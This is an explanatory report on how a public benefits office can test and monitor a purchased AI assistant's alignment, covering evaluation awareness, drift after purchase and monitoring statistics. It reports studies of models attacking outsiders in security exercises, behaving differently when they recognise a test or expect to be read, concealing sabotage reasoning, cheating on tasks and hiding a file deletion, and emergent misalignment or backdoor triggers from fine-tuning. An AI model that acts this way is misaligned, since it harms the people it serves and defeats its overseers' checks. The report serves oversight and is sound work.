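After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but even with all 16 edits in place it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models.

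These were long security exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to other work. A benefits assistant has shorter and simpler tasks. But asking a bidder's assistant what it would do for a claimant with no food tests only its answer. The office still has to check whether the assistant passes such a claimant to a caseworker, including late in a conversation about something else.

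A silent trial is the closest the office can get to real inputs before acceptance. For a month, the bidder's assistant receives a copy of each live query, and staff compare its answers with those claimants received. This tests the assistant on two million real questions without any claimant depending on its answers. It can't test real conversations, because claimants don't see the assistant and so can't reply to it. The office would also have to let the bidder handle claimants' data before awarding the contract, which the law may not allow.

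### Whether the system behaves the same way when tested

A language model can recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and unlike a lorry's brakes, it may behave differently as a result. This is a harder problem for a buyer than a small sample, because repeating the same test does not solve it.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured both the behaviour and the awareness. They gave eight models security exercises in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and a record of earlier failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

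Two models would have passed if this had been a purchase test, but the result is hard to interpret. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified that purpose 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models did both much more often, so their better scores may come from better alignment, from recognising the test, or from both. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

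GPT-5.5's perfect score of zero has a different weakness. When the model held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles to an attack in its reasoning, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. A buyer who sees only the score can't tell whether a model stopped because of its limits, because it noticed the test or because it saw no way to succeed.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of its runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may do things that it would not do to real people, so Astra's attack rate of 32% could be too high. Awareness can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on what kind of test the model thinks it is taking.

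A smaller experiment by Anthropic tested the effect of observation more directly. Researchers paused the record of Mythos 5's incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that the operators would not read the answer. Anthropic does not regard the effect as large, but it matters to a buyer because a model may be less frank when it expects its answers to be read.

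All these measurements depend on models writing down what affects their behaviour. In separate tests for sabotage of safety research, AISI checked whether models reasoned about sabotage but presented their work as harmless. Among runs that began with reasoning about sabotage and continued the sabotage, it found this mismatch in 65% for Claude Mythos Preview, against 5% to 8% for two older models. AISI does not know why the rates differ. A model's account of its work can differ from its reasoning, so a buyer shouldn't take the account as proof of good behaviour. For the same reason, reasoning that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't notice one.

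These testers had to build a convincing imitation of the internet, but the benefits office can put real questions from past claimants through the real chat window. Test awareness is therefore probably a smaller problem when the assistant answers questions than when it acts through tools. Making a test of those actions realistic is also risky, as AISI found after deliberately leaving its internet connection open. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the summer's incidents had different causes, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the tests. If the office connects a bidder's assistant to live case records, someone should monitor the test while it runs.

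### What a gate can still exclude

Supporters of a single check at purchase rightly reply that testing can exclude bad systems even if it can't certify that a system is good. An assistant that fails one query in 100 has only a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent tests, and almost no chance of passing all of 3,000. If the office allows no breaches of privacy, one confirmed breach is enough to refuse the bid, however many other answers are clean.

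In one test, Anthropic researchers simulated an earlier attack in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran the simulation with eight ordinary Claude models and a version of Opus 4.8 that they had trained to cheat on its tasks. The cheating version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the ordinary models never did. A purchase test based on this exercise would have rejected the cheating model, but it would also have approved Mythos 5, which took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs of a different exercise.

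Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating a model's failure as important evidence even if it failed only because it had correctly worked out that the test was fake, partly because some models state that they are in a simulation even during real use. A supplier might still offer this as an excuse, but the buyer has a further reason to be strict. Claimants may lose their benefits if the office accepts a bad assistant, which is worse than losing one bidder by wrongly rejecting a good one. This reason is weaker if only one or two suppliers are bidding, or if the assistant would replace a telephone line that already gives many wrong answers.

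A test before purchase is less useful for choosing between similar systems. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it. One was trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task had a legitimate obstacle. The other was not, and it did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, though the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. A buyer choosing between the same two versions with the same test results could easily have made the same choice.

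Ranking bidders by failure count is also risky because some assistants may recognise tests more readily than others, and the one with the fewest failures may simply be the best at recognising them. The office can reduce this risk by rejecting every bidder above a set failure rate and ignoring small differences in test scores among the rest.

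## How alignment can change after purchase

An assistant can pass every test the benefits office sets in September and still fail the following June. The office then has to find out which of five possible things changed, both to repair the fault and to settle who should pay for it.

| What changes | Example at the benefits office | Who brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's components | A new model version agrees too readily with claimants | The supplier |
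| The buyer's components | The office trains the model on its own old letters | The office |
| The accumulated context | After 40 messages, the assistant stops following the privacy rule | Nobody in particular, since ordinary use is enough |
| The setting | A factory closes and thousands of urgent queries arrive | Outside events |
| The standard | Parliament shortens the time allowed for appeals | The legislature, or the office itself |

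People often call all of this drift. The word properly means gradual change, though, and two of the best-documented failures took hours or days.

### The supplier changes the system

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the model had the same default personality for all of them.

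The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

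Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the evaluations that could affect the launch tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the evaluation results and the user trial. That trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem.

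OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A buyer whose contract required notice only of important changes might therefore not have received any.

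A supplier can also change a system's behaviour without retraining it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a 7 July update to code upstream of the chatbot, which accidentally restored old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

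There are other explanations for what Grok did. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had already edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, Musk blamed the foundation model, complaining that he had spent hours on the instructions while "too much garbage" came in from the model. These accounts can all be partly true, since a model with a bad tendency may behave acceptably until somebody changes its instructions.

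At two million queries a month, the benefits office's assistant would answer about 44,000 in 16 hours. If its supplier had made a similar mistake and corrected it as fast, quarterly tests would probably not have detected it.

### Different versions under one brand name

Some buyers may hope to limit this risk by choosing a developer with a good reputation. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results that bear on this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

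| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

A product described only as running on Gemini could have had a cheating rate anywhere from 8.0% to 62.8%, depending on the model. Even within the Gemini 4 family, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. The changes in the table mostly favour the buyer because the newer models cheated less, but an office could see a similarly large increase in cheating if its supplier went back to an older or cheaper model.

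The figures are rough. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and notes that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Some versions do behave alike. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested three successive OpenAI models in 475 runs each. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Differences that small could easily be due to chance. A brand name is therefore some evidence of how a model will behave, but an office that has tested one version still has to find out whether the next one resembles it.

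### The buyer changes the system

The benefits office can itself cause a failure by rewriting the assistant's instructions, connecting a new tool, or fine-tuning the model (training it further on the office's own examples). The effects of fine-tuning are the hardest to predict, because training on a narrow set of examples can change unrelated behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on unrelated ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the model answered a request for code with insecure code and did not warn the user. On a selection of open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. When the researchers changed the requests so that the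 user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code no longer produced broad misalignment. The apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code itself. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models.

A benefits office is more likely to train a model on bad advice than on insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. Misalignment can also start in the supplier's own training. Faisal reports research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned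 to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment.

The damage may be easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI linked the effect to patterns of internal activity associated with a villainous character, and restored good behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. But the office would first have to notice the problem, and an assistant trained on letters about housing benefit might show it only when somebody asked about something else.

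Fine-tuning on harmless examples also carries a risk, though a smaller one. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, widely used instruction data raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from about 5% to about 30%. That model is long out of date and current ones may be more resistant, but the experiment is close to what a real buyer would do. An office that trains its assistant on 5,000 polite replies from caseworkers to change its tone may also weaken its guardrails, the trained or added limits on what the system will do.

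Responsibility is easier to assign here than in most cases because the office chose to change the model. Responsibility is less clear if the supplier sold the fine-tuning service and said the model's safeguards would still work afterward.

### Context accumulates

A system can drift from its instructions during a single long conversation, even if nobody changes its components. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, then give an answer many messages later that broke its own rules. Similarly, the benefits office's assistant might offer a hungry claimant a caseworker in the second message but not in the sixtieth.

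In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to models over several turns. Performance fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task, mostly because the models became less consistent. The study measured accuracy rather than alignment, but the result matters to an office whose claimants rarely give all the facts in their first message.

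In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives over a long run. In the hardest setting, the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but all the models drifted to some extent.

The subject of a conversation, as well as its length, seems to affect how a model behaves. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that tracks how closely each is behaving like a helpful assistant. Conversations about coding kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the nature of AI, moved them away from it, to where harmful answers were more likely. A distressed claimant resembles the vulnerable users more than the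 programmers, so an office that tests with brisk factual questions may miss this shift.

The evidence is more mixed for agents that revise their own work. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a small open model try to improve its own answers for up to 20 rounds on 189 tasks. They tracked an index of how far the answers had moved in meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern. A rise means the answers changed, but not necessarily for the worse. The index tended to rise from round to round on 68 tasks and stayed level or fell on the other 121, so drift was not inevitable over these rounds. Quality improved in programming and mathematics, where the model broke none of the constraints the researchers had set. On questions about truthfulness it broke them 170 times, and more than half of these breaches were fabrications.

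Most of these failures come from tendencies the assistant already had at purchase. If an assistant starts each conversation afresh and tends to stop following the privacy rule after 40 messages, it had that tendency when the office accepted it, and a test with long conversations could have revealed it. The exception is an assistant with lasting memory, because its notes did not exist when the office tested it.

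### The setting changes

The University of Michigan's hospital used a widely sold model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital turned the model off because it was raising false alarms. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alarms to changes in the patient population caused by the pandemic, not to a software update.

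Market prices can also shift after a model is deployed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites Zillow Offers, a US house-buying business that collapsed in 2021 after its pricing model systematically overvalued homes in a changing market.

Users can also find new purposes for a system. When OpenAI reviewed the update that had made ChatGPT more sycophantic, it observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. Flattery does more harm in a conversation about stopping medication than in a request for a recipe, so the same degree of sycophancy had become more serious as people's use changed.

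Suppose the benefits office's assistant fails to pass on 2% of claimants who have no money for food, and the office tolerates up to 100 such failures a month. At 2,000 queries a month from this group, there are 40 failures. Then a large factory closes and the number of queries rises to 10,000 a month. At the same 2% rate, there are now 200 failures, so the assistant is no longer acceptable even though the way it answers has not changed.

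An office can sometimes foresee changes, like seasonal deadlines and planned benefit reforms, and include them in the test before purchase. But nobody could have been expected to test a hospital model in 2019 for the patients of April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The standard changes while the system stays the same

For years, common formulas for estimating kidney function adjusted the result upwards for Black patients, which could delay their placement on a transplant waiting list. In 2022 the US organ transplant network barred hospitals from using such formulas for this purpose. Results that had been acceptable became unacceptable, although the calculation had not changed. These formulas are far simpler than AI systems, but a language model's answers can also become outdated when standards change and the model does not.

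*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes continual alignment as the part of continual learning that deals with drifting preferences, safety constraints and norms. The main technical danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new sharply worsens what a model could do before. For example, a supplier that retrains the assistant on new appeal rules might damage its handling of personal data. The paper describes three broad remedies: mixing old examples into the new training, restricting changes to parameters that matter for earlier tasks, and putting the new material in separate modules. Alignment adds a difficulty because retraining must override some old preferences while preserving others, as when the assistant must unlearn the old deadline but keep the old privacy rule.

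Under continual alignment, the supplier retrains the model when the standard changes, which carries the risks of any change the supplier makes to the model. If the change is to a deadline, editing the rulebook that the assistant searches is safer than retraining the model.

A harder case helps test the whole classification. Suppose the office runs its own copy of the assistant on a server with no outside connection. Nobody edits the weights, instructions, tools or rulebook, and the assistant keeps no memory between conversations. On 1 April a new law cuts the time for appeals from 60 days to 30, but the assistant still tells claimants they have 60. Has its alignment changed?

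By the definition used here, the assistant's alignment has changed, because the fit between behaviour and intentions can worsen when either one changes. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change, a term from Peter Geach. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, and he really is an uncle even though nothing may have happened to him. Similarly, it would be odd to tell a claimant who missed the deadline that the assistant was as well aligned as ever.

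A supplier could fairly object that it sold a system, not a promise about future legislation. Whether the assistant still meets the standard depends on how the parties wrote it. If the contract required answers that match "the benefit rules in force on the date of acceptance", the assistant still meets it on 2 April, though it is now of little use to the office. If the contract required answers that match "the benefit rules in force", the assistant fails on 1 April. The supplier is not to blame for the law under either wording, but the second makes somebody responsible for keeping up with it, and the office is likely to hear of a new benefits law before the supplier does.

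The case for checking alignment only once, at purchase, is strongest for this frozen copy. The office has ruled out hidden updates, careless fine-tuning and accumulating memory. If it were buying a tool to transcribe old paper files, the remaining risks might be small enough to ignore for years. For an assistant that explains the law, isolation removes some causes of failure but also prevents the supplier from repairing it remotely.

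### Real change or late discovery

When a defect appears in month 14, the system may have changed, or it may have had the defect all along. The difference affects who is responsible. The exception for latent defects covers only those that existed at acceptance, so under a one-time requirement the office may have a claim over an old, hidden defect but not over a new one.

The same fault, causing the same harm, can be a change after purchase for one buyer and a flaw already present at purchase for another, depending on when each accepted the service. A company that accepted a service built on ChatGPT in March 2025 would have experienced the sycophancy update as a change, while one that accepted the same service on Saturday 26 April would have accepted the flaw with it and discovered it a day or two later.

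The most direct way to tell the two apart is to ask the accepted version and the current version the same question many times, since a language model's answers vary. If the current version gives the wrong deadline in 12 of 200 attempts and the accepted version does so in 1 of 200, the office can reasonably conclude that something changed, because a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the counts are 12 and 11, the flaw was probably there from the start. If both versions give the same answer and it became wrong only on 1 April, the standard changed.

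This comparison requires the accepted version, which the supplier may have retired, or at least a good baseline. If the baseline has no question about appeals, the office can't use it to settle a dispute about them. The office also has to keep the assistant's instructions, tools and rulebook as they were, or it won't know which part caused the difference.

Sometimes a later change triggers a flaw that was already present. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model seemed well behaved until the phrase appeared, when the broad misalignment returned. An office could accept such a model, use it safely for ten months, and then happen to add the phrase to its instructions. The supplier would then blame the edit, while the office would blame the hidden flaw. It seems fairer to put most of the blame on whoever could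 have known about the flaw, since the office had no reason to think its edit was dangerous. Grok's case may be similar, if Musk was right about the underlying model and xAI was right about the code.

### Detecting changes behind an interface

A supplier can replace a hosted model with a newer, cheaper or compressed one without any visible sign, so the office has to look for changes in the model's answers.

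Such changes are easy to misread. The early study *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The first version of the paper reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March model called almost every number prime and the June model called almost every number composite, so neither was much good at the task. OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour, which could matter to users who relied on the old behaviour, but the test did not show that the model had lost an ability.

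Later work uses statistics to detect changes. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers to the same prompts from a reference copy of a model and from the service under test, then calculate whether the two sets differ by more than random variation would explain. With about ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration 77% of the time. Of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since a provider may compress a model to save memory or use different software without meaning to mislead anyone.

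The method needs a reference to compare samples with. Llama's weights are public, but the benefits office probably can't get a copy of its supplier's model. The office could instead save 20 answers to each of 100 questions on the day of acceptance and compare later answers with those. This would show whether the assistant still behaves as it did then, but not whether the office accepted the version the supplier had advertised.

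A cheaper method is available if the supplier reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes repeatedly requesting a single token and checking whether these probabilities shift. The method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. An office may not want a test this sensitive, since it would set off an alarm for many changes that no claimant could notice.

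A supplier that wanted to hide a substitution could make it much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) describes several ways to do this, such as sending only a fraction of queries to the cheaper model. If one query in 20 goes to the substitute, the original will still answer, on average, 19 of the office's 20 saved questions. The paper suggests secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but this requires the supplier's cooperation. Asking the assistant is not a reliable alternative, because a model has no dependable way of knowing that it has replaced another. AISI also found that when it asked models about their own attempts to cheat in its tests, they did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time.

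All these methods can detect a difference, but they don't show whether it matters. A new version might phrase everything differently and still get every deadline right, but a deliberate one-word edit to the instructions might ruin the answers about appeals while leaving almost all the others unchanged. The office therefore needs its alignment tests as well as a test for change, and a threshold for when a difference requires fresh approval.

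### An equation for decay

Catalini and colleagues offer a mathematical version of the idea that alignment needs upkeep. They are modelling an entire economy, in which AI can do more and more work that people can't afford to check. They write alignment as τ, a number between 0 and 1, and give its rate of change as:

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − τD

T is the human effort that goes into steering and verifying AI. It raises alignment (τ), but by less as τ approaches 1, because there is less left to repair. D is the pressure to drift, and it lowers alignment in proportion to the current level of τ. In the paper, D is the product of a sensitivity η and a measurability gap Δm, which is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If the two shares are equal, D is zero and alignment doesn't decay.

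Take a verification rate of 0.3 a year and a drift of 0.1 a year, chosen here for illustration. Alignment stops changing when the repairs equal the losses:

0.3(1 − τ) = 0.1τ, so τ = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75

Without verification, nothing offsets the loss, so alignment decays exponentially from 1 as e^(−0.1t), with t in years. After five years it is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

| Years after a perfect start | With verification at 0.3 | With no verification |
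|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Long run | 0.75 | 0 |

Verification makes a difference of 0.09 over the benefits office's three-year contract. Its advantage grows with time, so in this model a buyer with a short contract has less reason to pay for verification.

Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to check AI. They multiply the drift by a penalty for correlated errors if the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks. In this example, a penalty of three would raise D to 0.3 and lower the long-run level from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the checks might show no problem.

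The equation shows what follows from its assumptions but is not evidence for them. Alignment decays without verification in the model because Catalini and colleagues included a term that makes it decay whenever there is a gap. In an earlier equation in the same paper, the loss does not depend on the current level of alignment. With a drift of 0.1 and nothing to offset it, that equation would put alignment at 0.5 after five years instead of 0.61. The paper's curves are illustrative, so they are not evidence that either equation fits a real system better.

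The scale is also hard to interpret. An alignment of 0.75 means that three answers in four are acceptable only if somebody defines it that way. In the model, T is a share of human time, so it cannot exceed 1. With D at 0.1, a society that spent all its time on verification would reach an alignment of only 1/1.1, or about 0.91. This ceiling comes from putting a share of time and a rate of drift on the same scale, so an office should not read it as a limit on what checking can achieve.

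For a single purchased system, the equation's smooth curve is probably its least realistic part. GPT-4o became more sycophantic over two days and recovered after a rollback that took about a day. Grok's faulty update lasted 16 hours. The frozen assistant on the isolated server gives correct deadlines until 31 March and wrong ones from 1 April. Alignment moves in steps in all three cases, and the size of a step depends on what somebody changed, not on how much alignment was left. Many small steps across thousands of systems might average out to something like exponential decay, which is a better defence of the equation at the scale it was meant for.

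Verification alone doesn't repair anything, either. The model combines checking and steering in T, but the benefits office could find a wrong deadline in an hour and then wait six weeks for the supplier to correct it. A single number also hides trade-offs between properties. An update might make the assistant better at protecting personal data but worse at recognising hungry claimants, and whether τ has gone up or down depends on how the office weighs the two.

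## What monitoring after deployment can show

Somebody has to notice a fault that appears after purchase before the benefits office can repair it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as any measurement of an AI system, continuous or not, once the system is in at least partial working use. The definition includes components that interact directly with the system but excludes wider measures, such as how many firms have adopted AI. A caseworker who reads 20 of the assistant's answers every Friday is therefore monitoring it, and so is a program that checks every answer within a second.

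The study is publication AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its researchers began with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers followed citations and participants' suggestions to expand the set to 87 papers, then sorted excerpts from the papers and participants' remarks by theme. This method can show what practitioners find difficult, but not how often monitoring fails or which technique works best.

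### What there is to monitor

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, each with its own question. The definition of alignment as fit with the office's intentions and limits makes it possible to sort these categories by their relevance to alignment, though Rao and colleagues do not do so.

| Category | Question | Example at the benefits office | Bearing on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
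| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Are the appeal deadlines still right? | Direct |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Does the chat window load quickly? | Usually none, only service quality |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and high in quality? | Do claimants understand that the assistant can't decide claims? | Partial, since a slow or clumsy reply is only poor service |
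| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Can an uploaded document make it reveal another claimant's details? | Direct when an attack pushes it past the office's limits |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Does deleting a record also delete summaries of it? | Direct, because the office intends to obey the law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do fewer eligible people claim than before? | Only if the office has made this one of its aims |

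A supplier's dashboard showing 99.9% availability covers only the operational row. Operational failures can still matter to alignment when the failed component enforces a limit. If the link to the caseworkers' queue breaks, the assistant may respond correctly to a claimant with no money for food, but the claimant will not get the call they are waiting for.

The workshops gave more attention to human factors than the papers did, and less to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored. This gap is awkward for a buyer because the office's own claimants and caseworkers are the part of the system that no supplier can test in advance.

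### What practitioners lack

Participants wanted trusted guidelines for monitoring but had none. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and wanted thresholds for how far a system could depart from one before somebody had to act. One participant reported having no clear plan for what to do with an anomaly, so even monitoring that detects one might achieve little.

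Several of the barriers would affect a buyer more than a developer. Suppliers release features faster than their customers can arrange to monitor them, and a customer can't see what an outside application does with its data. Logs may be stored on different companies' machines and contain personal information that the law restricts those companies from sharing. Participants also had trouble hiring people qualified to run the monitoring.

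NIST's *New Report*, the page that announced the study, lists open questions about how often to monitor, whether to match monitoring to the level of risk, and how to combine automated and human checks. These questions are uncomfortable for supporters of a continuing requirement, because a contract that demands new evidence every three months, for example, sets an interval that has no established basis.

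### Four basic methods

The simplest method is to rerun a fixed test. On the day of acceptance, the office saves 300 questions with answers that its staff have approved. Every week it asks the same questions through the normal chat window, marks the replies and investigates each question that the assistant passed at acceptance but now fails. Because the questions stay the same, a cluster of new failures probably comes from a change in the assistant, or from a rule change that has made the approved answers wrong. The method misses anything outside the 300 questions. A supplier that learns the questions can also tune the assistant to them, so the office should keep them private and replace some each month.

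**Human review** uses real answers instead. The office draws a random sample, removes names, and gives the answers to reviewers with the rulebook in force that week. A second reviewer marks some of the same answers to measure how often the two agree. The inputs come from real use, and the assistant cannot tell which answers will be reviewed. This removes one advantage that evaluation awareness could give it in a test before purchase. However, some answers are hard to mark promptly. For example, reviewers may not know whether advice about eligibility was right until a tribunal rules on the case. Rao and colleagues found the same complaint in the literature, that correct labels are often late, expensive or missing.

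**User reports** can come from any of the two million monthly queries, whereas reviewers read only a few. Such reports helped expose the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. But claimants can report only what they notice, and few would notice a wrong deadline. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, so a flattering assistant might draw few complaints while it was doing the most harm.

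**Incident records** preserve what the other methods find. For each confirmed failure, the office records the conversation, the model version, the instructions in force, the harm and the correction. Staff can then see when separate complaints all followed the same edit to the instructions. The number of incidents is a poor measure of the failure rate, because a rise from six in February to 12 in March may mean that the assistant became worse or that twice as many people used it. Records are also useful only if somebody reads them, as Anthropic found when it discovered a January incident in August.

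### How long a change can stay hidden

Suppose reviewers read 400 randomly chosen answers each week, and the office investigates whenever they find ten or more violations of its limits. As long as the assistant breaks a limit in 1% of answers, reviewers would find an average of four violations a week. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of uncommon events, the chance of finding ten or more is about 0.8% a week, so the office would get a false alarm about every 2.4 years.

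Now suppose the rate rises to 3%. The average week produces 12 violations, and the chance of at least ten is 76%, so the average wait for an alarm is 1/0.76, or about 1.3 weeks. This is fast for a contract that asks for quarterly evidence, but the assistant answers about 460,000 queries a week, so it would give roughly 18,000 unacceptable answers in that time.

| Change in the violation rate | Violations in the weekly sample after the change | Average wait | Violations among all claimants during the wait |
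|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | 12 | 1.3 weeks for an alarm | 18,000 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 6 | 12 weeks for an alarm | 83,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 25 weeks for one example | 1,150 |

The last row shows a tenfold deterioration, and the reviewers would need about 25 weeks on average to see even one example of it. One example would not be enough to show that the rate had risen, because at the old rate they would still have a nearly 10% chance of finding one in the same period. To expect a dozen examples a week, the office would have to review 120,000 answers a week, which is full-time work for 50 people at a minute per answer.

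The middle row shows a different problem. The evidence exists, but an alarm based on each week's count alone discards it. Methods of **sequential change detection** combine the evidence across weeks. In one common version, the cumulative sum, the office keeps a total that starts at zero each time it resets the alarm. Every week it adds the number of violations and subtracts five, a figure between the old average of four and the six it wants to detect. The office sets the total back to zero if it becomes negative and investigates if it reaches seven.

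Four weeks with 7, 6, 8 and 6 violations would give running totals of 2, 3, 6 and 7. The alarm would sound in the fourth week, although no week came close to ten violations. With these settings, the office would detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% in about seven weeks on average instead of 12, and have a false alarm about every two years. It would detect the jump to 3% slightly more slowly, in about a week and a half. An office could run both alarms, but it would have more false alarms.

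A cumulative sum makes better use of the violations reviewers find, but it doesn't help with those they never see. To catch rare failures, the office has to change which conversations it reviews. About 460 queries a week come from people with no money for food, so 400 reviews aimed at this group would cover most of them. These conversations are hard to find, because an assistant that fails to pass on such a claimant may not have recognised the emergency. The office would need a separate way to identify them.

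### Automated monitors

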